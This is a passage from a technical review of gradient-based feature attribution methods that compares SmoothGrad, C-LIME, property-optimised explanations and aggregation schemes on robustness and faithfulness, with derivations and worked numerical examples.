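| $e^x$ | $e^x$ | $e^{\delta^2/2}e^x$ | multiplied by $e^{\delta^2/2}$ | $(e^{\delta^2/2}-1)^2e^{2x}$ |

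Smoothing makes the attribution of $\sin x$ more robust and that of $e^x$ less robust, and it does not change the robustness of the attribution of $x^3$. With $\delta=1$, max-sensitivity falls by 39% for $\sin x$ and rises by 65% for $e^x$. This is consistent with the sensitivity theorem. For $e^x$, the average max-sensitivity around any input is exactly $e^{\delta^2/2}$ times the value at that input, so the theorem holds with equality even though smoothing raises max-sensitivity everywhere.

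These are raw scores. Scaling attributions to unit length cancels any constant factor, so smoothing then has no effect on the sensitivity of $\sin x$ or $e^x$. With more than one feature, smoothing that does nothing useful can still lower the sensitivity of the scaled attributions. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^3+x_2^3$, the gradients at $(1,2)$ and $(1.1,2)$ are $(3,12)$ and $(3.63,12)$. Smoothing with $\delta=3$ adds 27 to every score and leaves the raw distance at 0.63, but the distance between the unit-length vectors falls from 0.049 to 0.010 because both vectors now point in nearly the same direction as $(1,1)$.

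For $\sin(kx)$ the factor becomes $e^{-k^2\delta^2/2}$. Smoothing therefore removes rapid oscillations and leaves slow ones nearly intact. This helps if the rapid oscillations are an artifact of training, but it is harmful if the user is looking for them.

SmoothGrad also has an exact link to infidelity. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that its expected attribution is

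$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(z,f(z)\big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(x,\delta^2I),$$

the covariance of each feature with the output, divided by the variance of the noise. They proved that C-LIME, a simplified version of LIME, has the same expected attribution. C-LIME draws Gaussian samples around $x$ and fits an ordinary linear regression, without LIME's bins, distance weights or limit on the number of features.

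The formula is the same as the least-squares solution for minimum infidelity when the perturbation $I$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\delta$. SmoothGrad is therefore the most faithful attribution as measured by infidelity with these perturbations, and the plain gradient is the most faithful in the limit as the perturbations shrink to zero. If the perturbations instead have standard deviation $s$, the infidelity of SmoothGrad with $\delta$ exceeds the minimum by $s^2$ times the squared distance between the SmoothGrad attributions for $\delta$ and $s$. The next table applies this to $\sin x$ at $x=0$ with $s=1$.

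| $\delta$ | Sensitivity relative to the gradient | Gradient-matching loss | Infidelity above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.155 |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.014 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.155 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.748 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.978 | 0.355 |

As $\delta$ grows, infidelity falls and then rises while sensitivity only falls, as on MNIST. Once $\delta$ exceeds about 1.76, SmoothGrad has higher infidelity than the plain gradient. Gradient-matching loss rises from the start. For $x^3$, again with $s=1$, the excess infidelity is $9(\delta^2-1)^2$, which also falls until $\delta=1$ and then rises. Smoothing never changes the sensitivity in this case. Smoothing thus lowers infidelity by matching the perturbations, which does not require lower sensitivity.

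### A guarantee for bounded gradients

For models whose gradient is never longer than $M$, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues state that the expected attributions of SmoothGrad and C-LIME are Lipschitz with constant $M/(2\delta)$, regardless of the number of features. This condition excludes functions such as $x^3$ and $e^x$, whose gradients grow without limit. They argue that the Gaussian samples around two nearby inputs largely overlap, so averages over them cannot differ much.

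The constant is too small, as $\sin x$ shows. Its gradient is at most 1, so with $\delta=1$ the constant would be 0.5. But the smoothed gradient is $0.607\cos x$, whose slope reaches 0.607. The proof loses a factor of 2 when it replaces the integral of the absolute difference between two densities with their total variation distance, which is half that integral. The corrected guarantee is

$$\|E(x)-E(z)\|\le\frac{M}{\delta}\|x-z\| .$$

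Max-sensitivity is therefore at most $Mr/\delta$. This bound is useful for ReLU networks, whose plain gradients have unbounded local stability. For $\max(0,x)$, SmoothGrad returns the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x/\delta$. With $\delta=0.1$, its local stability never exceeds 4, and with $r=0.1$ its max-sensitivity never exceeds 0.39. But just beside zero, the attribution differs from the gradient by about 0.5.

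The guarantee covers expected attributions, not those computed from a finite number of samples. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues tested finite samples on small neural networks for three tabular datasets, one simulated and two real. The real datasets were for predicting company bankruptcies and online purchases. For each test point, they drew ten close neighbours and recorded the largest change in the attribution. With $\delta=1$, this change approached zero as the number of samples grew, and for SmoothGrad it levelled off after about 200 samples. On the bankruptcy data, attributions became robust with fewer samples when $\delta$ was smaller, the opposite of what the formula suggests. Sampling error was probably the main source of variation there, since wider noise makes the sampled gradients vary more.

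The experiments did not measure faithfulness. This omission matters because the real datasets' features had a standard deviation of 1 after scaling, so noise with $\delta=1$ is as wide as the data and each attribution averages over much of the dataset. Low sensitivity may then partly reflect the constant-attribution problem.

### Why studies disagree about the trade-off

Yeh and colleagues concluded in 2019 that sensitivity and infidelity need not conflict. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, emphasise the conflict. They argue that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model yields robust explanations without loss of faithfulness. For a non-robust model, smoothing with a kernel makes the explanations more robust but may make them less faithful. They prove that SmoothGrad has this trade-off and report supporting experiments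 with six explanation methods and four network architectures.

The claim about robust models is plausible if "robust" means low curvature. If the norm of the Hessian is at most $L$, the gradient's max-sensitivity is at most $Lr$, and Yeh and colleagues show that its infidelity is at most $\frac12L^2\,\mathbb E\|I\|^4$. Reducing the curvature lowers both bounds. Stable outputs alone are not enough, as the earlier example of $a\sin(x/a)$ showed. The claim that smoothing makes explanations more robust also needs conditions that rule out $x^3$ and $e^x$.

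Some later work defines faithfulness in a way that makes a trade-off inevitable. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) define fidelity error as the distance between the smoothed map and the original. This error is zero without smoothing, so smoothing can only increase it. They prove an upper bound proportional to the width of the noise, and the measured error rose consistently with the width on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The error itself need not be proportional to the width. For $\sin x$ with noise of width $\delta$, it is $(1-e^{-\delta^2/2})|\cos x|$, which grows roughly with $\delta^2$ at first and then levels off.

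In exchange, Ye and Farnia gain stability to changes in the training data rather than the input. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate halves of ImageNet and compared their gradient maps for the same images. Smoothing raised the overlap between the 500 most important pixels from 0.06 to 0.12, which is still poor on a scale where 1 means identical sets. They recommend less smoothing for debugging a model and more for studying the phenomenon it has learned.

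Mehrpanah (2025), in *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations*, describes SmoothGrad as explaining a surrogate model without the original's high-frequency components. This is true of SmoothGrad's expected attribution, which is the exact gradient of the averaged model $\mathbb E[f(x+\xi)]$. Whether that is unfaithful depends on whether the user wants to know how the model responds to infinitesimal changes or how it typically behaves near the input.

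The effect of other smoothing methods on faithfulness also depends on the measure. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) introduced MeTFA, which stabilises attributions by repeated sampling and a statistical test. The paper reports that MeTFA slightly reduced the faithfulness of some methods on traditional metrics but greatly increased it on new metrics designed to be robust.

The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robustness should help researchers find faithful explanations. Testing for robustness can rule out an explanation that changes for reasons unrelated to the model. But an attribution that is the same for every input is perfectly robust whether or not it is faithful, so faithfulness needs a separate check.

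*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that evaluators must specify what they mean by faithfulness and justify the choice by what the explanation is for, what it is meant to explain and which disclosure rules apply. Its case study is a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices, which tell people why a lender turned them down. If such a notice is meant to help applicants improve their chances, the attribution scores behind it should predict the effect of realistic changes in income or debt. Infidelity over those changes is then a better guide than gradient matching, and the lender should smooth the attributions only as long as that infidelity stays low.

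## Writing the metrics as loss functions and solving for the attributions

The width of SmoothGrad's noise gives only indirect control over an attribution, because widening it can lower sensitivity, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the model. Tadesse and colleagues proposed a more direct method in 2024 and published a revised version in July 2025. Their property-optimised explanations (POE) treat the attributions themselves as unknowns and solve for the ones that minimise a weighted sum of losses, one for each property the user wants. With gradient matching for faithfulness and some loss $\mathcal L_{\text{rob}}$ for robustness, the problem is

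$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_N}\ \lambda_F\sum_n\|w_n-g_n\|_2^2+\lambda_R\,\mathcal L_{\text{rob}}(w_1,\dots,w_N).$$

The user sets $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_R$, and only their ratio affects the solution. The full method can also include a smoothness loss and a complexity loss equal to the sum of the absolute scores.

Earlier work by the same group is part of the reason for leaving the balance to the user. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) also optimised attributions directly for chosen properties, and tested them first on simulated users and then on real ones. They found that robustness helped with reasoning about hypothetical cases, as mentioned earlier, and that faithfulness was important for checking whether a model had used a forbidden feature and for predicting its output. A compliance officer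 and a rejected loan applicant may therefore need different values of $\lambda_R$ for the same model.

### Why one input is not enough

Gradient matching has a separate term for each input, so on its own it can be minimised one input at a time. A robustness loss compares $w_n$ with the attributions at neighbouring inputs, which are also unknown, so the attributions need to be solved for together. Fixing the neighbours' attributions at their gradients while solving for $w_n$ can give the wrong solution, as a small example shows.

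Suppose that a model has one feature, that two similar inputs have gradients 0 and 1, and that $\lambda_F=\lambda_R=1$. If the robustness loss counts the squared difference once from each side, the total loss is

$$w_1^2+(w_2-1)^2+2(w_1-w_2)^2 .$$

The best $w_1$ is $2/3$ when $w_2$ is held at 1, and the best $w_2$ is $1/3$ when $w_1$ is held at 0. Together, these values give the input with the lower gradient the higher score, and their total loss is 1.11. Solving for both attributions jointly gives $w_1 = 0.4$ and $w_2 = 0.6$, with a total loss of 0.4.

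Updating the two attributions in turn, each time using the latest value of the other, also leads to 0.4 and 0.6. With more inputs, each attribution depends on its neighbours' attributions, which depend on those of their own neighbours, so a gradient well outside the neighbourhood of $x$ can affect the attribution at $x$.

This is why Tadesse and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the transductive setting, the user knows in advance all the inputs that need an explanation, so there are only $N$ vectors to find. In the inductive setting, inputs arrive one at a time, and the unknown is a whole explanation function.

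### Convexity

For fixed inputs, max-sensitivity, local stability and average sensitivity are all convex in the attributions, so averaging two candidate sets of attributions gives a score no higher than the average of their scores. For any two inputs, the difference between their averaged attributions is the average of the differences in the two candidate sets, and by the triangle inequality its length is at most the average of their lengths. Dividing by the fixed distance between the inputs preserves this inequality, as does taking the mean or the maximum over neighbours.

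An algorithm minimising a convex loss cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. Gradient matching is strictly convex, so the combined problem has exactly one solution for any $\lambda_F>0$. Evaluating a finished attribution method is harder than solving the transductive problem, because the evaluator has to search for the worst neighbour and $E(z)$ can vary erratically with $z$. The transductive problem compares only a finite list of pairs.

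The losses stay convex when neighbours must have the same predicted label, because the model's labels do not depend on the attributions. Scaling attributions to unit length, as Yeh and colleagues do before computing max-sensitivity, makes the losses non-convex. With one feature and a neighbour whose score is 1, the distance between the scaled attributions is 0 for any positive $w_n$ and 2 for any negative one, and no convex function has a step like this. POE therefore minimises raw distances, so anyone who later scales its attributions to unit length to score them is using a different metric from the one it minimised.

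### Average differences

The average form of the robustness loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{avg}}=\sum_{n,m}S_{nm}\|w_n-w_m\|_2^2,$$

where the similarity weight $S_{nm}=s(x_n,x_m)$ sets how strongly the loss penalises a difference between the attributions at $x_n$ and $x_m$. The weights must be symmetric for the solution below, but this is no real restriction. Since $\|w_n-w_m\|=\|w_m-w_n\|$, replacing both $S_{nm}$ and $S_{mn}$ with their average leaves the loss unchanged.

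Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the attributions $w_n$, and $G$ the matrix whose rows are the gradients $g_n$. The Laplacian $L$ is the matrix with $-S_{nm}$ in each off-diagonal position and, on the diagonal, whatever makes each row add up to zero. Expanding the squares gives

$$\mathcal L_{\text{avg}}=2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top LW),$$

where the trace adds up the contributions of the separate features. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives $2\lambda_F(W-G)+4\lambda_RLW=0$, or

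$$(\lambda_FI+2\lambda_RL)\,W=\lambda_FG .$$

In the example with two inputs, the weight between them is 1 and the equations are $3w_1-2w_2=0$ and $-2w_1+3w_2=1$, which give $w_1=0.4$ and $w_2=0.6$ as before.

The factor 2 in front of $\lambda_R$ comes from the double sum, which counts every pair twice. *Signal Processing on Higher-Order Networks* (2021), which covers smoothing signals on graphs, divides the sum by 2 instead. With that convention, equal $\lambda$s would give 0.33 and 0.67 in the example, so readers can't interpret a value of $\lambda_R$ unless the author states how the loss counts pairs.

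The next table shows how the ratio of the two $\lambda$s controls the balance in the example.

| $\lambda_R/\lambda_F$ | Attributions | Gradient-matching loss | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.143, 0.857 | 0.041 | 1.020 |
| 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.320 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.488, 0.512 | 0.476 | 0.001 |

A small $\lambda_R$ almost halves the robustness loss while barely reducing faithfulness, because the gradient-matching loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Reducing the robustness loss further sacrifices more faithfulness. Every row with a positive ratio is on the Pareto front, because any attributions that lowered one loss without raising the other would also have a lower weighted sum, and the solver would have found them instead.

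The same equation is standard in graph signal processing, where the inputs are nodes of a graph, the similarity weights are its edges and the gradients are a noisy signal to clean up. *Graph Signal Denoising Using Regularization by Denoising and Its Parameter Estimation* (2025) gives the solution as $(I+\alpha L)^{-1}y$ for a noisy signal $y$, which matches POE with $\alpha=2\lambda_R/\lambda_F$. The paper describes inverting such a large matrix as computationally demanding and lists approximations that take less computation, such as conjugate gradients. For POE the matrix is $N\times N$ and is the same for every feature, so the amount of computation depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of features.

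If no similarity weight is negative, each row of $(I+\alpha L)^{-1}$ has non-negative entries that sum to 1. Each POE attribution is then a weighted average of the gradients at the chosen inputs, so each feature's score stays within the range of its gradients at those inputs. SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but its weights depend only on the noise, whereas POE's depend on the similarity weights, the inputs and the ratio of the $\lambda$s.

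### The choice of similarity weights

In their transductive experiments, Tadesse and colleagues set every similarity weight to 1. The Laplacian then has $N-1$ on the diagonal and $-1$ everywhere else, and the equation for each input becomes

$$(\lambda_F+2N\lambda_R)\,w_n-2\lambda_R\sum_mw_m=\lambda_Fg_n .$$

Averaging over all inputs shows that the mean attribution equals the mean gradient $\bar g$. Substituting this back gives

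$$w_n=\bar g+\frac{\lambda_F}{\lambda_F+2N\lambda_R}\,(g_n-\bar g).$$

Every attribution shrinks towards the mean gradient by the same factor, wherever its input lies. Shuffling the inputs' positions while keeping each input's gradient the same would not change the solution. The loss therefore measures how much attributions vary over the whole set, but not how much they vary between neighbouring inputs.

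The functions $\sin x$ and $\frac1{10}\sin(10x)$ illustrate the problem. Their gradients, $\cos x$ and $\cos(10x)$, take the same values equally often over many full periods, so with equal weights they have the same robustness loss. But the second gradient changes ten times as fast with the input, so its local stability is correspondingly worse.

The shrinking factor also depends on $N$. With equal $\lambda$s, it is $1/5$ for two inputs and $1/201$ for a hundred, which makes the attributions almost constant. This happens because the robustness loss has about $N^2$ terms, while gradient matching has only $N$. Dividing each loss by its number of terms removes most of this effect.

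Weights that fall with distance make the loss local. Suppose that three inputs lie in a row, with equal $\lambda$s, a weight of 1 between adjacent inputs and a weight of 0 between the outer two. Deviations from the mean then shrink to a third for a steady trend in the gradients, such as $0,\,0.5,\,1$, and to a seventh for a zigzag, such as $1,\,-2,\,1$. *Signal Processing on Higher-Order Networks* describes this kind of smoothing as a low-pass filter, since it reduces rapid changes more than slow ones. If all the weights are 1, the deviations shrink to a seventh for both patterns.

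To match average sensitivity more closely, one can give each of the $m_n$ neighbours of $x_n$ a weight of $1/m_n$ and every other input a weight of zero. The loss is then the mean squared change over the neighbourhood, summed over inputs.

### Largest differences

The maximum form of the loss takes only the largest squared difference for each input. Tadesse and colleagues turn it into a program with quadratic constraints by adding one unknown $d_n$ per input:

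$$\begin{aligned}\min_{W,\,d}\quad&\lambda_F\sum_n\|w_n-g_n\|_2^2+\lambda_R\sum_nd_n\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\|w_n-w_m\|_2^2\le d_n\quad\text{for every }n\text{ and every neighbour }m\text{ of }n .\end{aligned}$$

Increasing $d_n$ increases the loss, so at the solution each $d_n$ equals the largest squared difference for that input. The solution has no closed form, because the neighbour with the largest difference can change as the attributions change. General convex solvers can handle the program, but if every input is a neighbour of every other, 1,000 inputs produce 999,000 constraints.

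The loss that Tadesse and colleagues print takes the maximum over all the inputs, however far apart, although they present it as a version of max-sensitivity. An evaluator who wants max-sensitivity has to restrict the constraints to neighbouring inputs.

For three inputs in a row with gradients $0,\,0.5,\,1$ and equal $\lambda$s, the solution by symmetry is $0.5-a,\ 0.5,\ 0.5+a$ for some $a$. The largest squared differences between each input's attribution and any other's are $4a^2$, $a^2$ and $4a^2$, so the total loss is $2(0.5-a)^2+9a^2$, which is lowest at $a=1/11$. The table compares this solution with the others.

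| Robustness loss | All inputs count as neighbours | Only adjacent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average form | 0.43, 0.5, 0.57 | 0.33, 0.5, 0.67 |
| Maximum form | 0.41, 0.5, 0.59 | 0.30, 0.5, 0.70 |

In this example, the choice of neighbours affects the attributions more than the choice between average and maximum. The average form smooths more because its loss is a sum over pairs, and a sum, unlike a mean, can exceed the maximum. Dividing the loss by the number of neighbours, which is two for each input when all the others count as neighbours, gives attributions of 0.375, 0.5 and 0.625, and the maximum form then smooths more.

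Both forms square the differences, while max-sensitivity does not. For a single input, squaring doesn't change the ranking of attributions, but it does change the solution of the combined problem. With two inputs whose gradients are 0 and 1, the squared loss never makes the attributions identical, however large $\lambda_R$ is, whereas the unsquared loss gives both inputs a score of exactly 0.5 once $\lambda_R$ reaches half of $\lambda_F$. Someone who wants near-duplicate applicants to get identical explanations might prefer the unsquared loss, which is also convex.

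The solution gives attributions only for the inputs in the list. Its largest difference is the maximum over those inputs, so it cannot replace a search of the whole ball around each one.

### Local stability as a constraint

Tadesse and colleagues describe local stability as a case of the average form in which the similarity weights depend on the distance between inputs. The natural choice is $S_{nm}=1/\|x_n-x_m\|^2$ for neighbours and zero for other pairs, which makes each term the squared ratio of the change in attribution to the distance between inputs. The loss sums these squared ratios, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola defined local stability as the largest ratio. Suppose 99 neighbours have a ratio of 0 and one has a ratio of 10. The mean squared ratio is 1, the same as if all 100 had a ratio of 1, but the local stability score is 10 instead of 1.

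The worst-case definition fits into the same framework as a constraint. The user chooses a limit $\kappa$ on the ratio and solves

$$\min_W\sum_n\|w_n-g_n\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|w_n-w_m\|_2\le\kappa\,\|x_n-x_m\|_2\ \text{ for all neighbours.}$$

The problem is convex, and it always has a solution because a constant attribution satisfies every constraint. The solution is the most faithful set of attributions, as measured by gradient matching, whose local stability on the listed inputs is at most $\kappa$.

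To compare this limit with the weighted average, consider separate pairs of inputs, with $\kappa=2$ for the limit and $\lambda_R=0.01\lambda_F$ for the average.

| Distance between inputs | Gradients | With the limit | Ratio | With weights of 1/distance² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0.49, 0.51 | 2 | 0.499, 0.501 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0, 10 | 4.9, 5.1 | 2 | 4, 6 | 20 |

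The two methods agree on the first pair. On the second, the weighted average flattens the attributions more than the limit requires, which makes them slightly less faithful. On the third, the weighted average allows a ratio of 20, because the attribution difference grows in proportion to the gradient difference. A lender who has promised that explanations will never change faster than a stated rate therefore needs the constraint.

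Both methods are also sensitive to near-duplicates in the data. If two records are almost identical but lie on opposite sides of a jump in the gradient, each method gives them almost the same attribution, about halfway between the two gradients. That attribution is wrong by about half the jump at both records.

### Other faithfulness losses

Infidelity can replace gradient matching in this method, because it is also quadratic in the attribution and gives a convex problem. For Gaussian perturbations of standard deviation $s$, infidelity exceeds its minimum by $s^2$ times the squared distance between the attribution and the SmoothGrad attribution computed with the same $s$. Minimising infidelity together with the average form therefore gives the same equation as before, with SmoothGrad attributions in place of the gradients in $G$ and $\lambda_Fs^2$ in place of $\lambda_F$.

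Tadesse and colleagues also consider function matching, which asks that the scores, each multiplied by its feature's value, add up to the model's output:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{func}}=\sum_n\big(w_n^\top x_n-f(x_n)\big)^2 .$$

Minimising this loss together with a robustness loss can give different inputs the same attribution, even when their gradients differ. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, the outputs at $(2,3)$ and $(1,4)$ are 6 and 4, and the gradients are $(3,2)$ and $(4,1)$. The vector $(2.4,\,0.4)$ reproduces both outputs, so using it at both inputs makes the function-matching loss and the robustness loss zero. Such a vector exists whenever the inputs are linearly independent, which they usually are when there are no more inputs than features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so with a few thousand images, a single map shared by all of them can minimise both losses.

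### New inputs: Gaussian process regression

In the inductive setting, the sums over inputs become integrals over the whole input domain $\Omega$, and the problem is to find the function $E$ that minimises

$$\lambda_F\int_\Omega\|E(x)-\nabla f(x)\|_2^2\,dx+\lambda_R\iint_\Omega\|E(x)-E(x')\|_2^2\,s(x,x')\,dx\,dx' .$$

Tadesse and colleagues approach this with Gaussian process regression. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Its kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. They use the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\Lambda^2)$, whose width $\Lambda$ sets how quickly the covariance falls as the inputs move apart. They treat the model's gradient at each of $N$ inducing points as a noisy measurement of an unknown explanation function $E$, and choose the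 most probable $E$ given these measurements.

The link with the losses comes from the logarithm of the normal density, which is quadratic. Take one feature, and let $e$ and $g$ be the vectors of its attributions and gradients at the inducing points. With measurement noise of variance $\varsigma^2$, the most probable $e$ minimises

$$\frac1{\varsigma^2}\|e-g\|^2+e^\top Pe,$$

where $P$ is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. *Learning Laplacian Matrix in Smooth Graph Signal Representations* (2014) uses the same connection between a Gaussian prior and a smoothness penalty for signals on graphs. Expanding the last term gives

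$$e^\top Pe=-\frac12\sum_{n,m}P_{nm}(e_n-e_m)^2+\sum_n\Big(\sum_mP_{nm}\Big)e_n^2 .$$

The first part is the average-difference loss with similarity weights proportional to $-P_{nm}$. The second part penalises the size of the attributions, which no robustness metric does. Tadesse and colleagues remove it by giving the process an unknown constant mean and letting the variance of that mean go to infinity. Every row of $P$ then adds up to zero. With $K$ as the matrix of kernel values and $\mathbf 1$ as a vector of ones, the result is

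$$P=K^{-1}-\frac{K^{-1}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top K^{-1}}{\mathbf 1^\top K^{-1}\mathbf 1}.$$

For a finite set of inducing points and a single feature, the equivalence is exact. Unlike the transductive solution, the regression also gives an attribution at any new input. Suppose two inducing points a distance $\Lambda$ apart have gradients 0 and 1, and $\varsigma^2=0.5$. Their attributions are 0.28 and 0.72, and the attribution halfway between them is 0.5. At $3\Lambda$ beyond the second point, the attribution is 0.506. Far from the inducing points, the explanation reverts to a constant, and it is robust there only because it does not depend on how the model behaves there.

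In tests with one-feature functions, Tadesse and colleagues found that inducing points close to the new input gave smaller errors than the same number spread over the whole domain, as long as the nearby points covered a range at least as wide as the kernel. However, local points require a new regression for every new input. They also bring back part of the original problem, because two neighbouring inputs then get their attributions from separate optimisations, and neither optimisation compares the two attributions.

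The general result is less secure than the finite one. The proposition lets $N$ grow without limit and sets the noise variance to $1/N$. More measurements with less noise determine $E$ ever more precisely, so for a continuous gradient the solution approaches the plain gradient and the smoothing disappears. The size of the effect follows from the eigenvalues of $K$, which grow roughly in proportion to $N$. If a pattern in the gradient has eigenvalue $N\mu$, the regression multiplies it by

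$$\frac{N\mu}{N\mu+\varsigma^2}.$$

With $\varsigma^2=1/N$ this factor tends to 1. To keep a fixed balance between faithfulness and robustness, the noise variance has to grow in proportion to $N$.

The proof also replaces $P$ with $K^{-1}$ in the limit. This step assumes that there is a bounded function whose kernel-weighted average over $\Omega$ equals 1 at every input. No such function exists for a Gaussian kernel and a bounded $\Omega$, since the average falls to zero far from $\Omega$. The derived loss also has an extra factor of ½ on its robustness term, so robustness has half the weight in the regression that it has in the loss the proof is meant to match.

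With several features, the prior gives them all the same unknown mean. If the average score is 5 for income and $-5$ for debt, the regression pulls both towards a common value, even if the user asked only for robustness. A separate mean for each feature would avoid this.

### When a kernel gives negative similarity weights

Following the proposition, Tadesse and colleagues set the similarity weights to the negative inverse of the kernel, $s=-k^{-1}$. They omit the minus sign in one passage, but it is needed because the loss would otherwise reward differences between adjacent inputs. Some weights can be negative even with the correct sign.

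Take three equally spaced inputs with a Gaussian kernel, and let $a$ be the kernel value for adjacent inputs. The distance between the outer two is twice as long, so their kernel value is $a^4$. Inverting the $3\times3$ matrix gives the weights

$$s_{12}=s_{23}=\frac{a}{(1-a^2)^2},\qquad s_{13}=-\frac{a^2}{(1+a^2)(1-a^2)^2}.$$

The weight of the outer pair is negative for any spacing. If the spacing equals $\Lambda$, then $a\approx0.61$ and the weights are 1.52 for adjacent pairs and $-0.67$ for the outer pair. The loss now falls as the outer two attributions move apart if the other differences stay the same.

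The table illustrates the effect by comparing the robustness loss of attributions that rise steadily, $(0,1,2)$, with that of attributions that rise and fall back, $(0,1,0)$, counting every pair once.

| Source of the weights | Adjacent pairs | Outer pair | Loss of (0, 1, 2) | Loss of (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel itself | 0.61 | 0.14 | 1.75 | 1.21 |
| Inverse kernel, $-K^{-1}$ | 1.52 | −0.67 | 0.34 | 3.04 |
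| Exact weights, $-P$ | 1.41 | −0.13 | 2.31 | 2.82 |

With the kernel values as weights, the steady rise has the higher loss, because its outer attributions differ by 2. With the inverse kernel, the rise and fall has almost nine times the loss of the steady rise, so this weighting gives a lower loss to attributions that keep changing in the same direction. Max-sensitivity over the three inputs is lower for the rise and fall, since no two attributions in $(0,1,0)$ differ by more than 1.

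A preference for steady trends makes sense in ordinary regression, where a Gaussian kernel encodes the assumption that the unknown function is very smooth. Under that assumption, if the middle value is known, a high value on one side makes a low value on the other more likely. But a user who asks for similar explanations of similar cases has not asked for steady trends. The preference would leave the explanations for the two outer patients further apart than if only differences between adjacent patients were penalised.

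The preference is much weaker in the last row of the table, which uses the exact weights for three inputs. This is another reason not to treat $-K^{-1}$ as the loss that the regression minimises on a small dataset. Negative weights also remove the guarantee that each attribution is a weighted average of gradients. In the transductive equation they can make the problem non-convex, so a user should check that $\lambda_FI+2\lambda_RL$ has only positive eigenvalues.

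Starting from non-negative similarity weights avoids the problem. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Sampling Theory of Graph Signals* (2015) builds a Gaussian prior from a graph with given weights by using $L+\delta I$ as the precision matrix, where a small positive $\delta$ is needed for a valid covariance. Recovering weights from a precision matrix is less reliable. *Graph Signal Processing* (2020) does this after correcting the matrix's diagonal so that each column sums to zero, but this does not guarantee that the weights are non-negative. *Learning Cartesian Product Graphs with Laplacian Constraints* (2024) adds a constraint to the estimation problem that the precision matrix must be a graph Laplacian.

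A prior built from a graph covers only the inputs in the graph, so each new input requires adding a node and solving again. For inputs with a single feature, the kernel $\exp(-|x-x'|/\Lambda)$ avoids this. The inverse of its matrix is zero except on the diagonal and between adjacent inputs, where the similarity weights are positive. The kernel therefore supplies attributions for new inputs without rewarding differences between the attributions of the outer inputs.

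## Direct optimisation compared with other ways to get robust attributions

The main argument for optimising attributions directly is that it gives the user control. Someone using SmoothGrad or LIME can widen the noise, but on the cubic and exponential functions this made SmoothGrad's attributions less faithful without making them more robust. Someone using POE raises $\lambda_R$ instead, and the robustness loss cannot go up. To see why, let $t=\lambda_R/\lambda_F$, and let $F$ and $R$ be the faithfulness and robustness losses of the solution for $t$. Let $F'$ and $R'$ be the losses of the solution for a larger ratio $t'$. Each solution is the best for its own ratio, so

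$$F+tR\le F'+tR'\quad\text{and}\quad F'+t'R'\le F+t'R .$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(t'-t)R'\le(t'-t)R$, so $R'\le R$. The first inequality then gives $F\le F'$. A larger $\lambda_R$ therefore never makes the attributions less robust or more faithful, if the solver finds the true minimum. There is no such guarantee for the width of the noise.

However, other methods also optimise, or change the model so that its attributions need less correction.

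### Combining several attribution methods

Bhatt and colleagues proposed in 2020 to mix two existing explanation functions, $E_1$ and $E_2$, into $wE_1+(1-w)E_2$, with $w$ between 0 and 1. By the triangle inequality, the mixture's average sensitivity is at most the weighted average of the sensitivities of $E_1$ and $E_2$. This bound does not support their conclusion that the mixture is at most as sensitive as either method alone. If $E_1$ is constant and $E_2$ is not, an equal mixture is half as sensitive as $E_2$ but more sensitive than $E_1$.

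They also claim that the best $w$ is always 0 or 1, so mixing two methods never beats choosing the better one. Their argument minimises the upper bound, which is linear in $w$ and so has a minimum at $w=0$ or $w=1$. But the mixture's sensitivity can be far below the bound. For a model with one feature, let $E_1(x)=x$ and $E_2(x)=-x$. Both have the same positive sensitivity, but the mixture with $w=\frac12$ is zero everywhere, so its sensitivity is zero.

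That mixture is useless as an explanation, but cancellation can also be useful. The attributions $2+\sin(50x)$ and $2-\sin(50x)$ both oscillate around 2, and their average is exactly 2. For squared changes, the best weight has a simple formula. Let $a$ and $b$ be the mean squared changes of the two attributions over the neighbourhood, and let $c$ be the mean dot product of their changes. The mixture's mean squared change is

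$$w^2a+2w(1-w)c+(1-w)^2b,\qquad\text{lowest at}\quad w^*=\frac{b-c}{a+b-2c},$$

provided that $c$ is smaller than both $a$ and $b$. If the changes are unrelated, $c=0$ and the minimum is $ab/(a+b)$, which is lower than either method achieves alone. Choosing a single method is best only when $c$ is at least as large as the smaller of $a$ and $b$.

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, extended this idea to any number of methods. Their technique, AGG, works as follows for a single input $x$:

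1. Apply $k$ attribution methods to $x$ and normalise their scores.
2. Draw 50 small perturbations, apply every method to the perturbed inputs, and record how much each attribution changes.
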